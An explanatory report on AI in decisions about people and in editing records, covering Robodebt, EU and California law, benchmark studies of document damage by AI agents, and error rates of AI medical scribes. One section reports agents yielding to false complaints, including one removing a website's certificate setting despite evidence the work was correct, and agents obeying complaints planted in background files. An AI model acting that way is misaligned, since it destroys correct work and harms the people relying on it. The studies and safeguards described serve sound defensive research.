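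Much of the conflict therefore goes away once an organisation separates the prediction from the decision. The person or tool that predicts repayment or disease more accurately should make the prediction. Deciding how many good borrowers to turn away to avoid one bad loan is a value judgement, and so is calling someone a fraud. Susienka's argument still applies, and it seems stronger for sentencing than for diagnosis. A patient mostly wants to get well and would probably accept a better diagnosis from any source, as long as a doctor takes responsibility for the treatment. A sentence is partly a statement by the public to the offender, which a machine can't make on the public's behalf.

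### Robodebt

Robodebt, the fixed-rule Australian scheme described earlier, is still the clearest case of large-scale automated error. Its central calculation was simple division, and people had approved every part of the design.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants reported their earnings by fortnight. The tax office mostly held annual totals from employers. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging annual income across fortnights would not be lawful without new legislation, but the government adopted the scheme in 2015 without passing any.

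From 2016 the software sent letters about mismatches, at a peak of about 20,000 a week, which was about as many cases as welfare agency staff had previously handled in a year. Each letter asked the person to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for work done years before. Anyone who couldn't find the old payslips had little evidence to give. If a person didn't reply, or confirmed only the annual total, the software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

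Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and correctly reported no earnings while she claimed benefits from January to June. The software would spread her wages over the whole year, so she would appear to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of her claim. It would then calculate that she owed back benefits she had been fully entitled to. The agency often added a 10% recovery fee, passed debts to private collectors and took money from people's tax refunds.

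From 2017, some people won appeals when members of the tribunal that hears welfare cases ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency dropped those debts without challenging the rulings in court, and kept using the same method on everybody else. The government conceded that such a debt was unlawful only in November 2019, after a local government worker named Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. By then, the scheme had wrongly claimed money from about 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that it had been "neither fair nor legal", and heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, on top of the repayments.

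Neither philosophical position would have been enough to prevent this. "Was overpaid A$4,000" is a description in Robbins's sense, so a rule against machine evaluations would have allowed it. A requirement to use the more accurate decision-maker would have helped only if somebody had compared the software's debts with payslips. The most damaging change was making claimants disprove debts that the agency previously had to prove. An agency with a far better AI system can make the same mistake today if it treats a claimant's silence as agreement.

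### What the law requires of the person in the loop

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by law, or has the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

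A firm can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve automated decisions without properly reviewing them. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The European Commission proposed new wording for the article in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text.

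The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and courts. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but for most remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

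These duties don't apply yet. A law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a separate written notice in plain language, with a human contact, and can ask for a description of their data that the system used. In a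 legal dispute, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system. The fine is only $500 per violation, so this burden of proof may matter more than the penalty.

The law has some large gaps. It doesn't define "primarily relies", according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). It leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, all of which a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). It also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that the system used. If a faulty tracker records a delivery driver as idle for two hours a day, a manager who checks the tracker's log will see the same two hours and confirm the dismissal.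 To catch the error, she would have to look at delivery receipts or talk to the driver. A separate California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

All these laws rely heavily on a human reviewer, but people often accept wrong advice from machines. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person doesn't guarantee that they are effective, especially when the system works faster than they can follow. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a study of military targeting, divides real control into understanding the system, having time to think, and being able to intervene, and points out that each can fail separately. The same is true in an office. A benefits officer may be well trained and have full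 authority to overrule the software, but with 200 cases to review in an eight-hour day, they have less than two and a half minutes for each.

### When an AI system may inform the decision

Taken together, the evidence and the law support using AI in decisions about people's treatment, income, work or freedom under these conditions:

- The AI system reports facts or predicts events that someone can later verify. It may report that an applicant missed three payments and estimate the chance of a fourth. It should not label her unreliable.
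- The organisation has compared the system with its current decision-makers on recent cases, including cases from each group of people it will affect. It has looked at both kinds of error, and it repeats the test when the population or the system changes.
- A senior person has decided openly which errors are worse and where to set any cut-off.
- A named person makes each decision. She can see the original evidence, has time to read it and is free to disagree, and she writes down reasons that she would be willing to give the affected person face to face.
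- The affected person learns that the organisation used AI, and can see and correct the facts before the decision takes effect. The organisation has to prove its case, even if the person doesn't reply.
- When an appeal succeeds, someone looks for the same error in everyone else's case.

An organisation that can't meet these conditions should not use the system even for advice, because a busy reviewer will tend to treat its advice as the decision.

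In some medical tasks, the AI system may be clearly more accurate than the clinicians who review it. Experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' overrides could then do more harm than good. But removing the clinician would leave nobody to notice an unusual patient or take responsibility for the treatment. A better arrangement is to send each disagreement to a second clinician who doesn't know which opinion came from the AI, and to record which opinion turns out to be right.

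## How AI editing damages existing records

Payments, contracts and decisions about people depend on written records. An AI system can damage a record while making exactly the change the user wanted, as it did in the joinery firm's invoice spreadsheet. Several studies from 2026 measured this kind of damage and found enough of it that nobody should let an AI system edit the only copy of an important file. Unlike a note that an AI system creates from speech, an existing record has an earlier version to compare with.

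### Why unrelated parts change

When a person corrects one cell in a spreadsheet, the other cells stay the same because she never types in them. A language model without tools has to read the whole file as text and generate a new one, token by token, with the correction included. Even the rows that should stay the same are the model's predictions of what the old rows contained. These predictions are nearly always right because the old rows are in the model's input, but nothing guarantees a match.

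Even a tiny error rate matters when a model rewrites a long file repeatedly. If a model miscopied one token in 100,000 (an invented figure), one rewrite of a 4,000-token ledger would have about a 4% chance of introducing at least one error. After 20 rewrites, that chance would be about 55%.

Reorganising a file adds another source of error because the model also has to assign each item to a place. If it sorts expenses into categories, it may leave out an entry that fits none of them or list a shared expense under two.

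An agent with tools can avoid the copying by running a short program that changes a single cell, but the program can also do damage. A Word document is a compressed folder of files written in a format called XML. In *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word documents, some agents unpacked this folder, changed the XML and packed it up again. Word may then fail to open the document, or may discard the changes without warning.

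### The split-and-merge test

Measuring this damage is difficult because someone has to know what the correct result looks like. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem with DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research test that uses only reversible edits.

One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. They ask the model to split the ledger into files, one for each category of expense. They then ask the same model, in a new session with no memory of the first, to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. The merged ledger should have the same contents as the original, so any difference is damage.

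The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, including any damage, and uses another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. Each run has ten round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrects anything along the way.

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models on 310 sets of documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. The documents are real and fairly short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each set also contains related files that the edits don't require, such as Hack Club's expense reimbursement policy in the ledger's set.

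The researchers scored the results with software, written for each field, that breaks a document into its parts and compares their meaning. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg makes no difference. A score of 100% means the software found no meaningful change.

### What the models lost

All 19 models damaged the documents, losing about half of the content on average over 20 edits. The table gives the share of content preserved by three of the best models and three others. The last column is the share of runs in which the score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip.

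| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it preserves at least 98% of a document after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the only field in which most models met it (17 of 19). Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose, so a contract is probably at more risk than a table of measurements.

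Most of the damage happened suddenly. A typical run was almost perfect for several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points in a single one. These large drops account for about 80% of GPT 5.4's total loss and a larger share of every other model's. Occasional miscopied tokens therefore explain only a small part of the damage.

The type of damage also depends on the model. Laban and colleagues separated deletion from distortion by counting the items in a document before and after editing. If a ledger of 200 entries comes back with 180 and scores 70%, the missing entries account for 10 points of the 30-point loss, and incorrect entries account for the other 20. Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

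Better models therefore do less damage, but the damage is harder to notice. Counting the entries in a ledger will reveal that 20 are missing, but not that 20 have the wrong amounts.

Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code. Their scores fell by about 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. With tools, an agent can change one line without rewriting the rest, but the models often wrote out whole files anyway, which is one reason they did worse. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for only 10%. Working with tools also gave the models two to five times as much text to process.

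AI editing damaged larger files more. In a separate experiment on five fields, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 edits, but only 59.9% of documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files from the main test raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. The difference was only 0.4 points after the first round trip, so a firm that tested a tool on one or two edits would probably miss the effect.

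### How the losses build up

If a model preserves a share *r* of a document in each round trip, and each trip starts from the previous trip's output, *r*ⁿ of the original remains after *n* trips. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% after one round trip. If that rate held, about 56% would remain after ten (0.943¹⁰).

The measured figure was 71.5%, so the loss slowed. GPT 5.4 lost about 4.5% of the remaining content per round trip over the first five round trips and about 2% over the last five. But it kept losing content, and its score dropped to 58.7% when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits.

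Repetition probably explains much of the slowdown. Most document sets had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones. In another experiment, GPT 5.4 preserved about 87% of the content when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times, compared with about 67% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues suspect that the main test would have shown greater losses without repetition. The loss may therefore not slow down for a bookkeeper who has an AI make a different change to the ledger each week.

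A model's score after one round trip is also a poor predictor of its score after many. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after the first (91.5% and 91.1%), and the constant-rate formula would put both at around 40% after ten. GPT 5 ended at 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1%.

The formula assumes that nobody repairs the document between edits, but a user can. Suppose someone compares the ledger with the previous version after each edit and restores whatever is wrong. This doesn't make the model more accurate, but it stops errors from accumulating because each edit starts from a correct ledger.

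### How far the results apply

The paper attracted a lot of attention, and Microsoft had published a response by mid-May 2026. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long jobs with little human checking. The test measures whether content survives, not whether the model completed the task or whether a user would be satisfied. The response adds that the tools used in the research were simple, and that commercial products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and software designed for particular kinds of file. It also says the results were not intended as an argument against using AI at work.

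These are fair points about the percentages. Few offices would let a model edit a ledger 20 times without checking it, so a firm should not expect to lose a quarter of its records. But Microsoft gives no measurements for the better-equipped products, and the test was easier than real work in some ways. Many business files are longer than 5,000 tokens, and real instructions are often vague. In about one edit in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which made the edit easier to reverse and may have inflated the score.

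The models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o preserved 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably do less damage, but there don't appear to be any published results for them on this test. A firm has to test whether they do little enough damage to be used on its own ledger.

### Commercial agents and Office files

Two later studies tested commercial agents on Excel, Word and PowerPoint files. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) introduced OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 editing tasks. Each task has a "contract" that lists what the agent must change and what it must leave alone.

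In one task, an AI agent can fail by changing too little or too much. A workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved figure is 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, a chart in a presentation and the conclusions based on the figure, without altering the source records or the figures for other states and months.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks but met all the requirements in only 42. The other eight all failed because a hidden worksheet had become visible. This might not matter in a private file, but it would matter a great deal if the sheet held the firm's profit margins and the file went to a customer.

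None of the three products tested met all the requirements in any of the 50 hard tasks. Each task required linked changes to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, based on two or three evidence files. Codex delivered files that opened correctly in 49 of the 50 tasks, so opening normally doesn't show that a file was edited correctly.

A score of zero makes the hard results look worse than they were, because failing any one check fails the whole task. Codex averaged 51 points out of 100 when given partial credit. The checks were also automatic, and Wu and Wu warn that they have not compared the verdicts with human judgement. In one medium-difficulty task, the checker rejected Codex's chart because it used the exact approved figure and the reference answer had rounded it. Even so, by the same checks, Codex failed to complete at least one requested change in every hard task, so its failures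 there went beyond unwanted changes elsewhere in the files.

Individual cases are more useful than the pass rates for deciding what to look for. WorkBuddy, another of the three products, appears to have replaced a formula that calculated an average with a fixed number. The number was correct that day, but the cell no longer updated when the source data changed. In another task, WorkBuddy was asked to change a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It did so, but it also deleted the condition that the supplier must first submit a compliant invoice, which someone who checked only the new deadline would have missed.

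*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 210 document tasks. The best combination, GPT-5.5 working through Codex with extra instructions for each file type, passed 67.1% of them. The automatic checks seem fairly reliable, since they agreed with a human reviewer on 122 of 128 sampled verdicts. But the documents were small and made for the test, so the pass rates may not carry over to a firm's own files.

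Excel files showed the sharpest decline. Averaged over all the set-ups, agents did better on Excel than on any other format for single edits, but they passed only about 6% of longer jobs within one workbook, compared with 23% for PDFs. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the parts of a workbook depend on one another. A wrong reference in one formula can affect many sheets, while a mistake on one page of a PDF usually stays on that page.

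The study describes three common failures. In the most frequent, an agent accepted a result because it looked plausible, without checking that the formulas or structure behind it were correct. Agents also lost track of the whole document during long jobs, for example by leaving old pages in a PDF. Some made a local change in a way that broke something else, such as a table or a formula.

DocOps also shows how much the software around a model matters. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks when it had only a fixed set of document commands, and 67.1% in Codex, where it could write its own programs. This supports Microsoft's point that results with a basic set of tools are weak evidence of how a well-designed product will perform. It also means that people choosing a product need to know more than which model it uses.

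### Damage caused by a false complaint

An agent can also damage a correct record because someone tells it the record is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 365 tasks. Each task started with correct work, which was then blamed for a later problem in a message or file. In one case, a teammate complained that the totals were wrong and blamed an earlier change to the calculations.

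The agent could find evidence that supported the existing work, but the deciding fact was in an outside system it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing information.

Across 14 recent models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made a harmful change. When the stronger models did damage, they had more often already found the evidence that the work was right. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website had no replacement for its security certificate but removed the certificate's setting anyway, which cut off secure access to the site.

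Damage was worse when the complaint came from someone in authority. When the complaint appeared in the project's background files, which agents tend to treat as part of the job, the agents accepted it and made the harmful change in 39.7% of runs.

Mao and colleagues tested three simple safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, and all three greatly reduced the damage. Without them, the models damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule that the agent must present new evidence before undoing or deleting finished work reduced this to 13.2%. Software that blocked such actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed a second time reduced it to 11.9%. A version of the software that blocked only when the agent already seemed to be giving in reduced it to 10.8%.

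All the complaints in the study were false, so it doesn't show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real mistake. That risk seems worth accepting for important records, because a person can still make the correction. If a customer says that her balance is wrong, the bookkeeper should check the invoice and the bank statement before telling an agent anything. The bookkeeper can then give the agent a specific correction, such as "change the payment on invoice 212 from €590 to €950", rather than "the balance is wrong, please fix it", which leaves the agent to decide what to change.

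### How to let an AI system edit a record

The evidence supports using an AI system to work out what should change, and ordinary software or a person to change it. Suppose Hack Club's treasurer wants the ledger split by category. She could have the model split it, as in DELEGATE-52, but then every date and amount would pass through the model. It's safer to ask the model for a two-column list of entry numbers and suggested categories. A spreadsheet can then attach the categories to the original entries and filter them into separate sheets. The model may still put an expense in the wrong category, but it can't change the amount or lose the entry.

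If the AI system has to edit the file directly, it should work on a copy. The person in charge saves the original under another name, in a place the system can't write to, and replaces it with the edited copy only after checking that copy. The next edit should start from the checked version. How long to keep older versions depends on how long errors usually take to surface.

Each request should cover one small change and include only the files it requires. In Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.2 scored 94.0% on average on instructions that involved a single kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6% on those that combined five, though the harder instructions may have differed in other ways too. Small changes are also easier to check. If the owner of the joinery firm asks for one invoice to change, she knows that exactly one row should differ afterwards. If she asks the system to tidy up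 the whole spreadsheet, hundreds of cells may differ, and she has no quick way to separate the damage from the improvements.

After every edit, she should compare the new version with the old one, and continue only once the new version has passed this check. The comparison is useful because nobody has to guess where the damage might be. Word can list the differences between two versions of a document. For a spreadsheet, she can use a comparison program, or a third sheet with formulas that test whether each cell matches the same cell in the old version. If the order of the rows has changed, she should sort both versions by invoice number first.

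Simpler checks are quicker but miss a lot. The table shows what each would catch in a ledger.

| Damage | Counting entries | Checking the grand total | Comparing every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry of €84 disappears | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A balance changes from €1,950 to €1,590 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Two customers' balances change places | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
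| An expense moves from travel to food | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| A fixed number replaces a formula | Misses it | Misses it until the data change | Catches it only if the comparison includes formulas |
| A hidden sheet becomes visible | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last two rows show the kinds of damage Wu and Wu found in Office files. To catch them, the comparison has to cover formulas as well as displayed values, and someone has to check the list of sheets. A quick test for formulas is to change one source figure in the copy and see whether the totals that depend on it change too.

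A language model is a poor substitute for this comparison. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how closely two versions of a document matched in meaning, its ratings agreed only loosely with their detailed scoring, and it tended to overrate damaged documents that looked similar to the original. Ordinary software is cheaper and more reliable for finding changed cells.

Users should lock formulas and source data. None of these studies tested whether locking reduces damage, but it should prevent changes like the one where a fixed number replaced a formula. Excel's sheet protection stops someone from typing over a formula in Excel, but agents sometimes edit files through programs that rewrite them directly and can ignore the protection. It is safer to keep source data, such as bank statements and signed contracts, in separate files that the agent can read but not change.

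Before relying on a tool, a firm can run a small version of DELEGATE-52 on its own records. It has the tool split a copy of last year's ledger by category and merge it again in a new session, then compares the result with the original. It repeats this with several other reversible edits, feeding each result into the next. A bad result is a good reason not to use the tool for that file. Even if the result is perfect, the firm should also check the split files, because a model can make a poor edit that happens to be easy to reverse.

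An AI agent should not have direct access to the authoritative record, even when it performs well. At the joinery firm, the agent could read a daily export of the ledger and write its proposed changes to a separate list, giving the invoice number, old value, new value and reason for each. The bookkeeper checks each proposal against the invoice or bank statement and enters the ones she accepts. If the old value on the list doesn't match the ledger, she knows at once that the agent misread the record or used an outdated copy.

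## Transcripts, notes and summaries as records

New minutes, medical notes and case notes have no previous version to compare them with, as an edited ledger does, so people can only find an error by checking a recording or remembering what happened. AI systems already write many of these records. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that about 40% of GPs (family doctors) in the UK say they have used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. According to the charity CARE (2026), 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care.

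### Four qualities of a trustworthy record

Records managers judge a record by four qualities, which the international standard ISO 15489 defines.

- Authenticity: the record is what it claims to be, and the person named as its author created it at the stated time.
- Reliability: it gives a full and accurate account of what happened. Ideally, someone who was there made it soon afterwards.
- Integrity: it is complete, and nobody has changed it without permission or without leaving a trace.
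- Usability: people can find it, open it and understand what it relates to.

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* requires government agencies to maintain all four in AI-generated records.

Reliability is the quality of a record that AI puts most at risk. People trust a till receipt because the till records every sale in the same way, and they trust a secretary's minutes because she was in the room and can answer questions about them. But an AI scribe can produce different notes from the same recording, and nobody can question it afterwards about what was said.

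Authenticity is weakened when a doctor signs a note that she didn't write and may not have read. Integrity is at risk because one meeting can produce a recording, a transcript, a summary and edited minutes that conflict, and often nobody has decided which is the official record. Usability usually improves, because typed text is easier to search than handwriting, but not if the only copy is in one employee's chat account.

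### From sound to filed note

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about stomach pain, and her husband comes with her. The doctor asks whether she is allergic to any antibiotics, and she answers "mm-hm". She mentions that she has lost weight. Her husband says that he takes tablets for anxiety. The doctor says the problem might be an ulcer, tells her not to take aspirin, and prescribes a month of tablets, which she should continue if the pain persists.

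Speech-recognition software first turns the sound into a transcript. It may treat "mm-hm" as noise and leave it out, which removes the only mention of her allergy. A cough could hide the word "not", turning an instruction not to take aspirin into an instruction to take it. The software can also invent words during silence or noise. It then has to work out who is speaking, and it may list the husband's tablets as his wife's. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a real draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

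A language model then turns the transcript into a summary. *For the record*, a review from September 2026, points out that this requires judgement about what matters and what can safely be left out, whereas a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said. Scholars quoted in Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* argue that a scribe therefore works more like a second clinician than a stenographer.

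In this example, the model might omit the weight loss, which could point to something worse than an ulcer. "Might be an ulcer" could become "ulcer". The instruction to continue the tablets if the pain persists could disappear. Taylor and colleagues saw a draft in which a conditional instruction had become "take for one month". The model can also add things that such notes usually contain. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes tests in which notes included "no masses found" although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

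Finally, the doctor approves the draft and it enters the patient's file. If she approves it without reading it carefully, the file may list an ulcer and medicine for anxiety, with no mention of an allergy. The next doctor will see an ordinary signed note. If the clinic has deleted the recording, nobody can check the note against it.

### How often AI scribes make mistakes

Taylor and colleagues provide some of the best figures from real consultations. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and checked 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of these and invented content in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe had included something from the conversation that didn't belong in the note or attributed something to the wrong person. Some drafts had more than one kind of error, and about two-thirds had no problems.

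The doctors judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts in two months would have contained such an error. Omissions were more common than inventions, but the doctors rated a larger share of inventions as serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions).

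These doctors were volunteers checking their own consultations from memory, usually later the same day, so they probably missed some omissions. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement when she reads it, but to notice an omission she has to recall something that isn't on the page. This gets harder after she has seen several more patients.

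Biro and colleagues tested two commercial AI scribes by having a researcher and a trainee doctor read out scripts based on 11 real consultations. They found 127 errors in 44 drafts, and 70% of the drafts had at least one. More than two-thirds of the errors were omissions.

The Ontario audit looked at 20 scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. Each supplier had produced notes from the same two simulated consultations. Nine products invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. In the approval process, accuracy counted for 4% of a supplier's score and presence in Ontario for 30%, and a supplier could score zero on accuracy and still pass.

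Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the audit tested products from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He is probably right that current products make fewer errors. His second point is weaker, because Ontario advised doctors to review the notes but didn't require them to confirm that they had.

Newer models seem to invent less but still leave things out. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study in which Grolleau and colleagues found 2 inventions and 25 omissions in 100 clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One summary could have caused moderate harm. These were summaries rather than notes of live conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from California.

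A low average error rate can also hide a dangerous error. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, or about 2%, but one of those errors was recording a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known".

### Notes written by people

People also write poor notes, especially when they're busy. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared films of 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals with the notes, which junior doctors had usually written. Of 1,230 points that could directly affect the patient's care, the notes recorded 4.1% incorrectly and left out another 28.3%. One patient said, "I still feel nauseous", but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". In another case, the surgeon wanted a urinary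 drain removed, but the note recorded that it should stay in.

That works out at about three missing or incorrect important points per ward round. Biro and colleagues also found about three errors per AI scribe draft, including minor ones. The settings were too different to say which is better, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that AI scribes are replacing a reliable system. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 ordinary consultations with the clinicians' notes and found that most of the notes left something out.

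Direct comparisons give mixed results. In a study described in the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated consultations. Thirty raters, who didn't know who had written each note, scored the human notes higher in every case. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some of the audio was difficult, with accented speech in two consultations, background noise in one, and both people wearing masks in one, according to NEJM Clinician.

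The clinicians in that study had an advantage because they worked from a recording and had no patient to look after. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial at a real outpatient clinic, where the AI notes scored slightly higher overall than the clinicians' own (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40). They were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. The trial compared only 18 pairs of notes, so the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

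An AI scribe is therefore most useful where the current notes are worst. Treloar and colleagues found that one junior doctor recorded 35.5% of the important points correctly and another recorded 88.9%. A hospital would gain much more from giving a scribe to the first doctor. Before buying one, a hospital should record a few dozen consultations with the patients' consent and compare the AI notes and its staff's notes with the recordings.

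### Social work

Social workers' notes can affect whether a child stays at home or an older person gets care, but there is much less evidence about errors in them. For the main study, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities (Browne Jacobson, *AI transcription in social work records*, 2026). Some described gibberish in the AI tools' output, and CARE reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts had entered official records.

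Interviews can show that such errors happen but not how often. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. That is a strong reason to keep using them if someone checks the notes properly. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that social workers don't agree on who is responsible for checking.

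A council can get a first estimate quickly. The Californian doctors' form covered only four kinds of error and how serious each one was, and took a median of 38 seconds to complete, not counting the time spent reading the note. If 20 social workers each rated ten drafts on the day of the visit, the council would have 200 ratings and a list of real mistakes to use in training.

### Data from scanned documents

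Scanned documents are easier to check than conversations because the original text remains on the page. RISE, a research support group at the University of Basel, regularly tests AI models on historical documents. The table lists the best scores out of 100 in an October 2026 copy of RISE's *Humanities Data Benchmark*.

| Document | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts in old German type, 18th and 19th centuries | Copy the text | 99.1 |
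| Index cards about companies, 1940s | Extract details | 96.9 |
| Company meeting minutes, 1930s–1960s | Extract names, places and signatures | 95.5 |
| Library catalogue cards | Extract details | 91.4 |
| Business letters, 20th century | Extract names, dates and places | 89.0 |
| Handwritten manuscripts, 15th century | Copy the text | 88.4 |
| Printed lists of companies, 20th century | Extract details | 61.2 |

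Each set has its own scoring method, so a score of 89 doesn't mean that 89% of the entries are right. Even so, the models do surprisingly better on medieval handwriting than on printed lists of companies, and by a wide margin. They can probably read the print easily but seem to have trouble working out which piece of text belongs in which field. Turning a transcript into a note poses a similar problem.

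The uneven skills and varying results described earlier appear here too. On business letters, Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, scored 89, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56. On the meeting minutes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92.0 and 25.4 in two runs from the same week. Different settings may explain the gap, but an archive could also change a setting without realising what it had done.

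An archive or firm should have someone enter 50 typical pages by hand and compare the results with the model's output before processing the rest. It should repeat this test whenever the model or settings change. Each extracted value should include the page number and, if possible, its position on the scan, so that a reader who doubts a date can quickly check the original.

### What archives, regulators and courts expect

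Public archives generally apply their existing rules to AI-made records. The New Zealand Government tells its agencies that the Public Records Act applies whatever technology they use. In August 2026, the US National Archives advised agencies that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record (GovExec, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026).

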